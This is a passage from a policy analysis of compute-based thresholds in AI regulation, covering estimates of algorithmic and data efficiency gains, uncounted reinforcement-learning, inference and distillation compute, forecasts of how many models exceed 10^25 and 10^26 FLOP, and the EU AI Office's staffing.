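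For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from new algorithms may have been only 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law, with chip performance doubling every two years. If so, developers with little compute benefited much less from new algorithms than the largest companies did.

This matters for a falling threshold because a model with today's capability has to become trainable at ever smaller scales. If improvements work less well at those scales, the requirement falls more slowly than C0 / g^t predicts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme case as an illustration:

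capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, the compute needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve, but eventually stops falling. A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute, both in arbitrary units. A developer who wants a capability of 10,000 needs a T of 1,000 when A is 10, and a T of 100 when A is 100. If A then rises to 1,000, the developer still needs a T of 100, because a run that small cannot use the better algorithms.

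Scale also affects how well a past rate predicts the future. When an algorithm works best at large scale, its advantage over the one it replaced grows as developers spend more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers can mistake this widening gap for a steady flow of new inventions. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at two-fold. A regulator wants to know how much further compute needs will fall from today's level, but a rate measured against LSTMs partly reflects gains that every developer already has.

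However, the experiments were small. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before the 2026 review without much growth in training compute, which better use of scale cannot explain. Ho attributes more of that improvement to better data.

### Better data and the choice of benchmark

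Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the contributions of data and methods separately. They chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two changes together gave a g of 1.57, below Epoch AI's range.

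Patel and Han give several reasons why their figure is so low. Some improvements help only in large runs, and the experiment left out others, such as training on text written by AI models. They also chose one recipe and one collection for each year, and these may not have been the best available.

Better data may help small training runs more than large ones, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite for algorithms. Patel and Han suggest that poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model has room to learn almost anything useful, but they did not test larger models. If Patel and Han are right, small developers could catch up faster than the experiments on algorithms imply, especially if they can also train on a larger model's outputs.

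The value of g also depends on how researchers measure performance. The Pile, one of the collections in the experiment, includes medical papers, computer code and court opinions. On Patel and Han's benchmark, which is mostly fairly easy multiple-choice questions, models trained on the Pile did worse than models trained on the older and much smaller collection of web pages. A test of medicine or programming might have favoured the Pile. Developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks, so estimates based on those benchmarks can overstate progress on other tasks. A regulator worried about models helping with biological weapons would need the value of g for that ability, which none of these studies measured.

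### The price of using a model

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of using a finished model to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

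A regulator cannot use 13 as the value of g, because the price of an answer depends on much more than training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 to remove this effect leaves almost 9, but that figure still includes changes in companies' profit margins and improvements in how they run their models. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

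Price and training compute can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer halves a model's parameters and compensates by training on three times as much text. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training takes 50% more compute, but each answer takes about half as much, so the developer can charge less. This makes sense for models with many users, and Patel and Han report that the largest developers train on up to 100 times as much data as would minimize training compute for the same performance.

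Researchers can remove some of these effects. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That factor drops to about 3 when the paper compares only openly available models, where competition limits profit margins, and adjusts for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this is close to the 2024 estimate of 3 and Amodei's guess of 4. The agreement supports a g of 3 less than it appears to, because *The Price of Progress* measures the efficiency of running models, while the 2024 study measures the efficiency of training them.

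### What the uncertainty does to a falling threshold

Suppose two regulators both start with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and lower it every year, one assuming a g of 1.8 and the other a g of 5.3. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 2.9 after one year and about 26 after three. After five years, the first regulator's threshold is 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the second's is 2.4 × 10^21, about 220 times lower. By comparison, the fixed European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

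The two regulators would supervise very different groups of developers. The higher threshold would still be above the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses to help identify general-purpose models. The lower one would be far below that figure and would cover ImageGPT, a 2020 image model trained with about 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 4.1 × 10^22 after five years. A regulator who assumed g was 1.8 would then have a threshold 13 times too high, and developers could build models with that capability without coming under the rule. A regulator who assumed 5.3 would have a threshold 17 times too low and would be supervising many models that lacked the capability. Ho's wider range of 2 to 50 would put the thresholds about ten million times apart after five years.

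More frequent corrections would limit the error, which compounds for as long as a wrong rate stays in force. But correcting the rate every year would require measuring a single year's progress, and Ho and colleagues warn that their method cannot do that reliably. The line-drawing method uses recent models and responds faster, but a few unusual models can skew its estimate.

Keeping a threshold fixed also amounts to assuming that g is 1. Every estimate of historical progress described here is above 1. Even at g = 1.8, the compute needed for a capability falls 19-fold in five years. The evidence for a downward trend is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular schedule.

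## Capability gains that training compute does not record

Most estimates of algorithmic progress cover only pre-training, but developers now produce much of a model's ability in other ways. They train the model further with reinforcement learning, let it compute for longer before it answers, or train it on a stronger model's outputs. Each method can make a model much more capable while adding little or nothing to its counted training compute.

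Definitions of training compute differ in which activities they count. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the preamble that explains the law, covers computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data written by a model). The table compares this with California's law, as summarised in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and with Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training.

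| Operations | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Heim and Koessler's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Later training by the developer | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted | Not mentioned | Not counted |
| Training a stronger model to learn from | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not counted |
| Answering users after release | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

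### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Heim and Koessler gave their advice when fine-tuning added little compute to pre-training. The highest share they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Researchers had established scaling laws only for pre-training, so nobody could say how much capability an extra operation of fine-tuning would add.

Heim and Koessler knew that later training could improve a model a great deal even if it used little compute. They cite a 2023 estimate that post-training enhancements were worth up to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26. They wanted regulators to allow for this by judging finished products such as ChatGPT when choosing the threshold, and suggested that regulators might lower the threshold by a further factor of ten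 or so in case developers found better enhancements.

Reinforcement learning has since taken up a larger share of training compute. A model attempts problems, such as mathematics or programming problems, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. For OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, this stage probably added only about 1% to training compute. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart for Grok 4 in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pre-training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that level by the autumn of 2025, but they were probably not far from it.

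Reinforcement learning can use as much compute as pre-training, which is too much to leave out of the total. If a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for each, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above the European threshold, while pre-training alone is well below it. Measuring every fine-tuned version is a burden, and that is still a good reason to exempt companies that make small changes to someone else's model, but it hardly applies to the original developer's own large run. The lack of scaling laws is a better objection to counting reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published performance curves for it, but only for a few tests and without the compute figures. The curves suggest that an operation used for reinforcement learning does not produce the same improvement as one used for pre-training, so adding the two together gives only a rough measure of ability.

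These gains require the least extra compute while reinforcement learning is a small part of training. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. A cumulative threshold therefore misses most of the early improvements but captures later ones. For this reason, the European definition, which is cumulative, has held up better than the advice to count only pre-training.

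Developers still have to decide which compute to include in the total. The European Commission excludes compute used to train a reward model, which scores another model's attempts, but its general rule includes anything that contributed to the final model's capabilities. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware formula. Each reinforcement-learning stage used 32 extra chips to run a language model as a judge. The developers counted those chips separately, but another developer might reasonably have left them out.

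Large-scale reinforcement learning could also make more companies responsible for models they did not originally train. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the one-third limit for modifications, but a reinforcement-learning run as large as the original pre-training would far exceed it.

One treaty proposal listed in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, separately, post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit would apply even to a developer who started from a model that someone else had pre-trained.

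### More computation for each answer

Inference is the computation a trained model performs when someone uses it. A model performs more inference when it writes out a longer chain of reasoning, tries a problem several times, or works as an agent that uses software tools over many steps. None of this changes the model's parameters, so its training compute stays the same.

In OpenAI's charts for o1, about 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from roughly 20% to 80%, while about 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning also makes extra inference more useful, because it teaches a model to make good use of a longer chain of reasoning. In one comparison of a model before and after such training, its reasoning became about 30 times longer, and the extra length improved its performance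 more than the training did at a fixed length. A threshold that counts reinforcement learning would have recorded the small amount of compute used for that training, but not the inference compute that produced most of the gain.

No law discussed so far counts inference after release towards its threshold, and the words "prior to deployment" in the AI Act appear to exclude it. Soon after o1 came out, Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that models like it challenge compute thresholds.

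*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that combines the two kinds of compute:

a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b reflect how much training and inference compute each contribute. Epoch AI has estimated that it takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute to match the gain from 100 times as much training compute. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these are increases of three and two, which would make b two-thirds of a. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then need about 1,000 times as much inference compute to match one trained with 10^26. *Beyond Training* uses the same two training figures to illustrate how far inference might make up for less training, but does not present them as a measurement.

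At that rate, an answer that normally costs a tenth of a cent would cost a dollar. This would be too expensive for many everyday products, but an attacker who needed only a few good answers could afford it. Inference therefore weakens a threshold more when the regulator is worried about a single catastrophic misuse than when it is worried about a model's effect on millions of users.

A combined measure would be hard to put into law because inference compute isn't a fixed property of a model. One customer may ask for a quick reply, while another may leave the same model working overnight. Total inference compute would be no better, since it depends largely on how popular the model is. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that inference took about four times as much compute as training, and predicts that inference's share will grow. That ratio doesn't measure how capable the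 model is when it produces any one answer.

The AI Act addresses inference once a model is above the threshold. Providers must assess risks throughout the model's life. The European Commission also advises providers who contest a classification to describe the tools the model is likely to use and how much text it can process at once. But neither applies to providers of models below the threshold, however much computation their customers use.

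### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation lets a smaller "student" model benefit from the training of a stronger "teacher" without repeating it. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported fine-tuning an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model. The student solved about 73% of a set of AIME math problems, whereas a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47%. The 800,000 examples were a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens in the student's pre-training.

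Developers can improve a small model by training it on extra text or by distillation, which trains it on the outputs of another model, the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that training on extra text takes many trillions of tokens and that its returns soon diminish. A FLOP count includes all of that extra training, but for a distilled model the European count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

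The annex to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models expressly excludes the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's summary, concludes instead that smaller versions of a general-purpose model keep that status because the original model's compute still counts. The confusion is understandable, since the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model.

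There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because one large model may teach hundreds of small ones, and adding its full training compute to each would put a model that runs on a phone in the same class as the teacher. New York's original RAISE Act covered some student models because of which model taught them, regardless of their own compute. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the clause as applying to smaller models with capabilities similar to the teacher's. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that removed the clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

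Distillation matters less if a threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, because a student is usually weaker than its teacher. It matters much more if the threshold is meant to track every model with a particular dangerous ability, since a student may have that ability and still fall below the threshold, even when its teacher has faced years of regulatory scrutiny.

### Hooker's critique and Ball's incentive argument

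In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the language model developer Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Better data, fine-tuning and inference all improve a model without a matching increase in training compute. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, so a regulator cannot easily tell whether it has chosen the right threshold. In her view, legislators never properly justified 10^25 or 10^26, and some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already occur in much smaller models.

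Much of Hooker's evidence is about small models that outperform larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model, beat the older BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. However, training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, a model with 4.5% of the parameters takes just as much compute if it trains on 22 times as much text. The comparisons show that size is a poor guide to ability, but they are weaker evidence against using training compute to judge it.

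Hooker also complained that governments had not specified which operations to count, which left room for developers to manipulate the total. The Commission's 2025 guidelines addressed much of this with rules for synthetic data, merged models and distillation. They did not cover inference, which is now her strongest objection. She would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures of risk.

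*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an earlier Hyperdimensional essay by Ball, argues that a threshold gives AI companies another reason to reduce compute, a cost they already want to cut. The more they succeed, the less the threshold covers. American banking law, by contrast, regulates banks partly by size, and banks generally want to grow despite the extra rules. Ball pointed to a Cohere model that came out a year after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it with about one-eighteenth of the parameters.

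Ball thinks neither raising the threshold nor leaving it alone would work well. If regulators raise it along with the largest training runs, it covers only a few rich companies that already test their models, and smaller developers soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If regulators leave it at 10^26, cheaper computing eventually brings much of the industry under the rule. Ball would keep at most a reporting duty for the largest runs and rely more on existing law and voluntary standards for testing.

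The incentive to get under the threshold is probably strongest for developers just above it. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a developer who cuts a run from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^25 saves about $1.4 million on computing, and the cost of complying with the AI Act could easily matter more than that. A company planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its compute by nine-tenths to avoid the same duties, and its competitors would be unlikely to do the same. Leading companies can also put any savings from better methods into a stronger model. Ball's argument therefore applies best to developers close to the threshold and to types of computation that the law does not count.

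### DeepSeek-R1 and the largest training runs

Supporters of thresholds reply that small models may sometimes beat large ones, but the best language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the GPT-4 era, says. If new dangers appear first in the most advanced models, they argue, a regulator that watches the largest training runs will find them early.

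*Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) argues that DeepSeek-R1 undermines the idea that FLOP can reliably indicate a system's impact, because it performed about as well as leading American models with much less compute. According to DeepSeek's published figures, R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the later training that produced R1 added relatively little. The total is about a third of the European threshold and about a sixth of what GPT-4 took.

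R1 came close to o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, so it arguably had "high-impact capabilities" as the AI Act defines them. It did not trigger the presumption, though the Commission could still have considered designating it. R1 followed o1 by several months and did not clearly surpass it. R1 is therefore good evidence that a threshold can miss a model that catches up with the leaders, but much weaker evidence that the most advanced abilities will first appear in a small training run.

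The comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4 is stronger evidence against the supporters' claim, because both models were among the leaders in the summer of 2025 and the larger training run did not produce a clearly better model. But a threshold doesn't need to rank the leading models correctly as long as it covers all of them. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered both GPT-5 and Grok 4, although it missed R1.

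The claim is difficult to test for 2026 because developers rarely publish the training compute of their leading models. Ho's observation that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute counts somewhat against it. *Beyond Training* goes further and rejects the idea that training compute determines capability at the frontier, but it keeps thresholds as a first screen. That seems right, since large training runs still help identify who might build a leading model, even though they no longer reliably indicate which model is best.

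### Which gains a lower threshold would catch

A lower threshold would catch many models that owe their ability to reinforcement learning, if the law counts cumulative compute. If regulators had cut the EU threshold by a factor of three a year from December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act, it would have been about 3 × 10^24 FLOP when R1 came out, and R1 would have been just above it. If the law counted only pre-training compute, regulators would have to build in a larger margin, and a schedule based on pre-training efficiency alone would probably lower the threshold too slowly.

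A lower threshold covers a distilled model only if the threshold falls to the compute counted for that model's own training. It would then also cover ordinary models trained with the same compute but without a strong teacher. Legislators could avoid this by covering distilled models according to their origin, as New York first planned, but they would need a way to identify the teacher model.

A training compute threshold, whatever its level, does not count inference after release. A model below the threshold at release therefore stays below that threshold, even if users later find ways to make it far more capable. A regulator can still lower the threshold until it covers the underlying model, and then require tests that give the model plenty of time and tools.

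## How many models and developers a fixed threshold captures

A fixed threshold misses capable models that need little training compute, but the number of models above it still rises every year. Developers spend more on training, each dollar buys more operations, and more companies can afford a run of a given size. In the spring of 2025, two groups of researchers each forecast that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, then two or three, would reach dozens or hundreds by the end of the decade.

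### Why the count speeds up

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about 4.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Spending on hardware has roughly tripled each year, and better chips and longer runs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. At that rate, a developer whose runs always use a tenth as much compute as the leader's passes a fixed threshold about 18 months after the leader, and one whose runs use a hundredth as much passes it after about three years.

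Most models are much smaller than the largest one. A threshold close to the largest runs covers only a few models, but as training runs of all sizes grow, the same threshold falls in a size range where models are more common. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, conclude that more new models will exceed a fixed threshold each year than the year before. Both forecasts count every model ever trained above the threshold, so the total cannot fall, even when companies withdraw old models.

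### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI projected the number of what it calls notable models, which are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, historically significant or the best of their time at some task. The projection has six inputs. Three of them determine the size of the largest training run in each year:

largest run = cost of the computing cluster × speed per dollar × length of the run

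The cost is the purchase price of the hardware. It is far higher than the rental prices Heim and Koessler quote for a single run, because the developer can reuse the cluster.

The fourth input is the number of notable models released each year, and the fifth is how many of those use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The last is how compute was spread over models of different sizes from 2010 to 2024. Epoch AI scales this spread to the projected largest run, randomly draws the expected number of models from it, and counts those above the threshold.

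| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, past trends continue and there are about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, so companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their spending. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation soon, and many developers compete near the frontier. Even in the conservative scenario, the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises about sixfold between 2027 and 2030, because companies with large enough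 clusters can keep using them to train more such models.

Epoch AI checked the scenarios by adding up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need. The total for 2030 was unreasonably high in the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch AI reduced the spending in both. It also asked 13 of its own staff to forecast two of the inputs. Their average answers were close to the paths it had chosen, which is somewhat reassuring but hardly an independent test.

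### What the projection leaves out

Epoch AI can count only publicly known models, and it adds them some time after release. This probably matters little for the largest models of a given year, which tend to attract attention, but more as a threshold falls behind the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be notable or well documented. For a threshold as far behind as 10^23 FLOP was in 2025, Epoch AI thinks the true number of published models could easily be four times its projection. At 4.6-fold growth, the largest run in 2030 would use more than a thousand times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, so the median of 235 is probably an undercount too.

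Some notable models are missing because nobody has estimated their training compute. Only 44 of the 70 notable base models in 2023 had an estimate. Epoch AI expected the gap to become less important by 2030, but leading developers now publish so little about their training that it may well have widened.

The projection counts training runs and ignores variants made by further training, so DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built on it count as one. The European Commission groups a provider's models similarly, but the projection would miss a company that modified another provider's model heavily enough to become a provider itself.

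The projection's six inputs do not include algorithmic efficiency, so it estimates how many models will be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but not how capable they will be or how many smaller models will match them. More efficient algorithms could also change the count, because a company that can get the model it wants with 5 × 10^25 FLOP may decide not to pay for a larger run.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

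Kumar and Manning start with the total amount of computing used for AI and work down to individual models. They combined two estimates of the total's annual growth: 6.3-fold, based on past training runs, and 3.4-fold, based on an analysis of chip supply and data centres. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher, a choice they describe as subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold.

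They then assume that developers use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments and to answering users. They divide the training share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, which was fairly stable. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it used 90% of all training compute, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That would have been enough for six models averaging 2 × 10^25 FLOP each.

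The forecast also depends on the share of each year's training compute that goes into the largest run. GPT-3 used 46% of the total recorded for 2020, while Minerva, a Google model, used 15% in 2022. Kumar and Manning let this share vary widely, but they adjusted it for later years because they expected more companies to train at the largest scales, as xAI, Inflection and Mistral had recently begun to do.

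"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval, 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval, 45 to 148). It forecasts that the number of models released each year with at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest run to date will stay at about 15.

Some of these models will be outside the AI Act, such as Chinese models available only in China. Kumar and Manning were unsure whether the Act covered image and video generators, but the Commission's guidelines now generally include large ones that take text prompts. The forecast could also be too low because it leaves out companies that modify existing models.

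### Why the two forecasts differ

If Epoch AI's median grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 120 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. This is higher than Kumar and Manning's 81 but within their interval, so the disagreement is modest.

Much of the difference between the two forecasts probably comes from the order of their steps. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, all models share a limited amount of compute, and the fraction available for training them falls in 2027. Epoch AI projects the largest run and the number of models separately, then fits the models below that run. Apart from the check on electricity, nothing in its projection prevents a very large run from coinciding with many others nearly as large. The forecasts also use different growth rates, 4.6-fold and 4.1-fold a year, although one describes the largest run and the other all computing for AI.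 That difference compounds to a factor of about 1.6 over four years.

The ranges are not directly comparable. Kumar and Manning's interval is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true number if their model is right. Epoch AI's three scenarios describe how the industry might develop, and Epoch AI does not assign a probability to the conservative or the aggressive one.

Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the database misses a growing number of large models, both forecasts will be too low.

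### Checking the forecasts against known models

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It looks for candidates among recent releases from companies with enough hardware, models with top benchmark scores, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The list has 33 models, the latest from mid-2025. Another 22 are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI cannot confidently rule them out.

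Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for xAI's Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10^26. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI labels it speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. The list does not include Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 and describes as the largest known run. GPT-5 used roughly a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, which would place it almost exactly at 10^26.

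That makes three or four known models, far fewer than the 10 that Epoch AI's median scenario projected by 2026 or the 30 by the start of 2027. Two explanations are plausible, but public evidence is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

Companies have trained fewer very large models than expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the leading developers were putting a lot of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a company wants to be sure of its methods before it pays for a long run. This would weaken Epoch AI's forecast more than Kumar and Manning's, which already allows for most compute going to experiments and to answering users. But the large runs may only be delayed, since the experiments are partly preparation for them.

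The other explanation is that the models exist but nobody outside the companies can count them. The list contains nothing from the past year and a half, when many new models came out, and developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. Some models are also never released, and Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may still apply to models a company keeps for its own use. Even a complete list of released models could therefore be shorter than the Commission's.

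The 33 models on the list at the 10^25 FLOP threshold are consistent with Kumar and Manning's starting point of about 30 in April 2025. A rise to 165 by the end of 2028 would be a fivefold increase in about three and a half years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, which suggests that growth has continued but does not provide a count.

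### From models to developers

Twelve developers account for the 33 models on Epoch AI's list.

| Country | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 |
| China | Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
| France | Mistral (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together trained 19 of the models. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the known developers are xAI and, if the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is right, Anthropic. OpenAI would join them if GPT-5 turned out to be just above the threshold.

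The total of 12 is uncertain. Aramco, Huawei and Inflection are on the list only because of models that Epoch AI estimates at 1.0 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30% in a provider's own estimate, and an error that size could put all three below the threshold. Epoch AI considers only nine of its 33 estimates highly precise. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute.

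Other developers were just below the threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and would have needed about a quarter more compute to appear in the table. The list stops in mid-2025, so the number of developers above 10^25 FLOP is probably now higher than 12. The number with duties under the AI Act could still be lower, because some developers may not offer their models in Europe.

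Neither forecast includes the number of developers. The list averages almost three models per developer, but the count ranges from one for Nvidia to eight for OpenAI, so dividing the forecasts by three would be unreliable. The average could also rise if a few companies release new models more often, or fall if many newcomers each train one. Epoch AI's conservative scenario assumes that only one or two developers keep paying for the largest clusters, while its aggressive scenario assumes that investment spreads across many more models.

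The European Commission should know how many developers have models above the EU threshold, because those developers must notify it. *Article 52* of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission appears to have published neither the list nor a count of notifications by early December 2026.

The number of companies that sign the EU's code of practice is a poor substitute for the number of developers with systemic-risk models, since it could be higher or lower. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Smaller providers can therefore sign it even if none of their models comes near 10^25 FLOP, and a company above the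 threshold can decline to sign and comply in some other way.

The Commission's first requests for information roughly indicate how many companies it deals with. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they complied with copyright rules, which apply to general-purpose models of any size. The Commission also sent questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name these developers and said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional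 duties.

### The regulator's capacity

When the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Other reports give slightly different figures, probably for the same unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a September New York Times article that also put the safety unit at about 40 and said shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement.

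The unit has 36 staff for 33 known models, or about one person per model. If it stayed the same size until the end of 2028 and Kumar and Manning's median proved right, each person would have four or five models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. On these numbers, that would only restore the current ratio of about one person per model.

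The ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because much of the work concerns companies rather than individual models. OpenAI has eight models on the list, but the Commission does not need eight accounts of how the company protects its computers from theft. The unit has three people for each of the 12 developers on the list. Models also need less attention once their providers withdraw them. The number of models matters most for testing, since each new model may have abilities the last one lacked.

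Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them joined the unit, it would roughly double. But hiring has been difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two of the AI Office's staff had left in 2025 for Britain's AI Security Institute, which began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. The Commission could pay outside experts to do some of the testing, but Lawfare notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

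Staff numbers matter less for a law that mainly requires reports, as California's does. A state office that receives 80 reports instead of three can choose which to read closely. A report the office doesn't read may still be useful if journalists or researchers find a problem in it.

### Whether a larger count is a fault

If a threshold is meant to cover every model above some level of capability, the legislator should expect the count to rise, because more models will exceed that level and later ones will generally exceed it by more. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 will be as capable as one that would have taken about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2023. If efficiency grows only 1.8-fold a year, the 2023 equivalent is still 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. A legislator who thought a 10^25 FLOP model needed supervision in 2023 would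 need a good reason to exempt the more capable model trained with the same compute in 2028.

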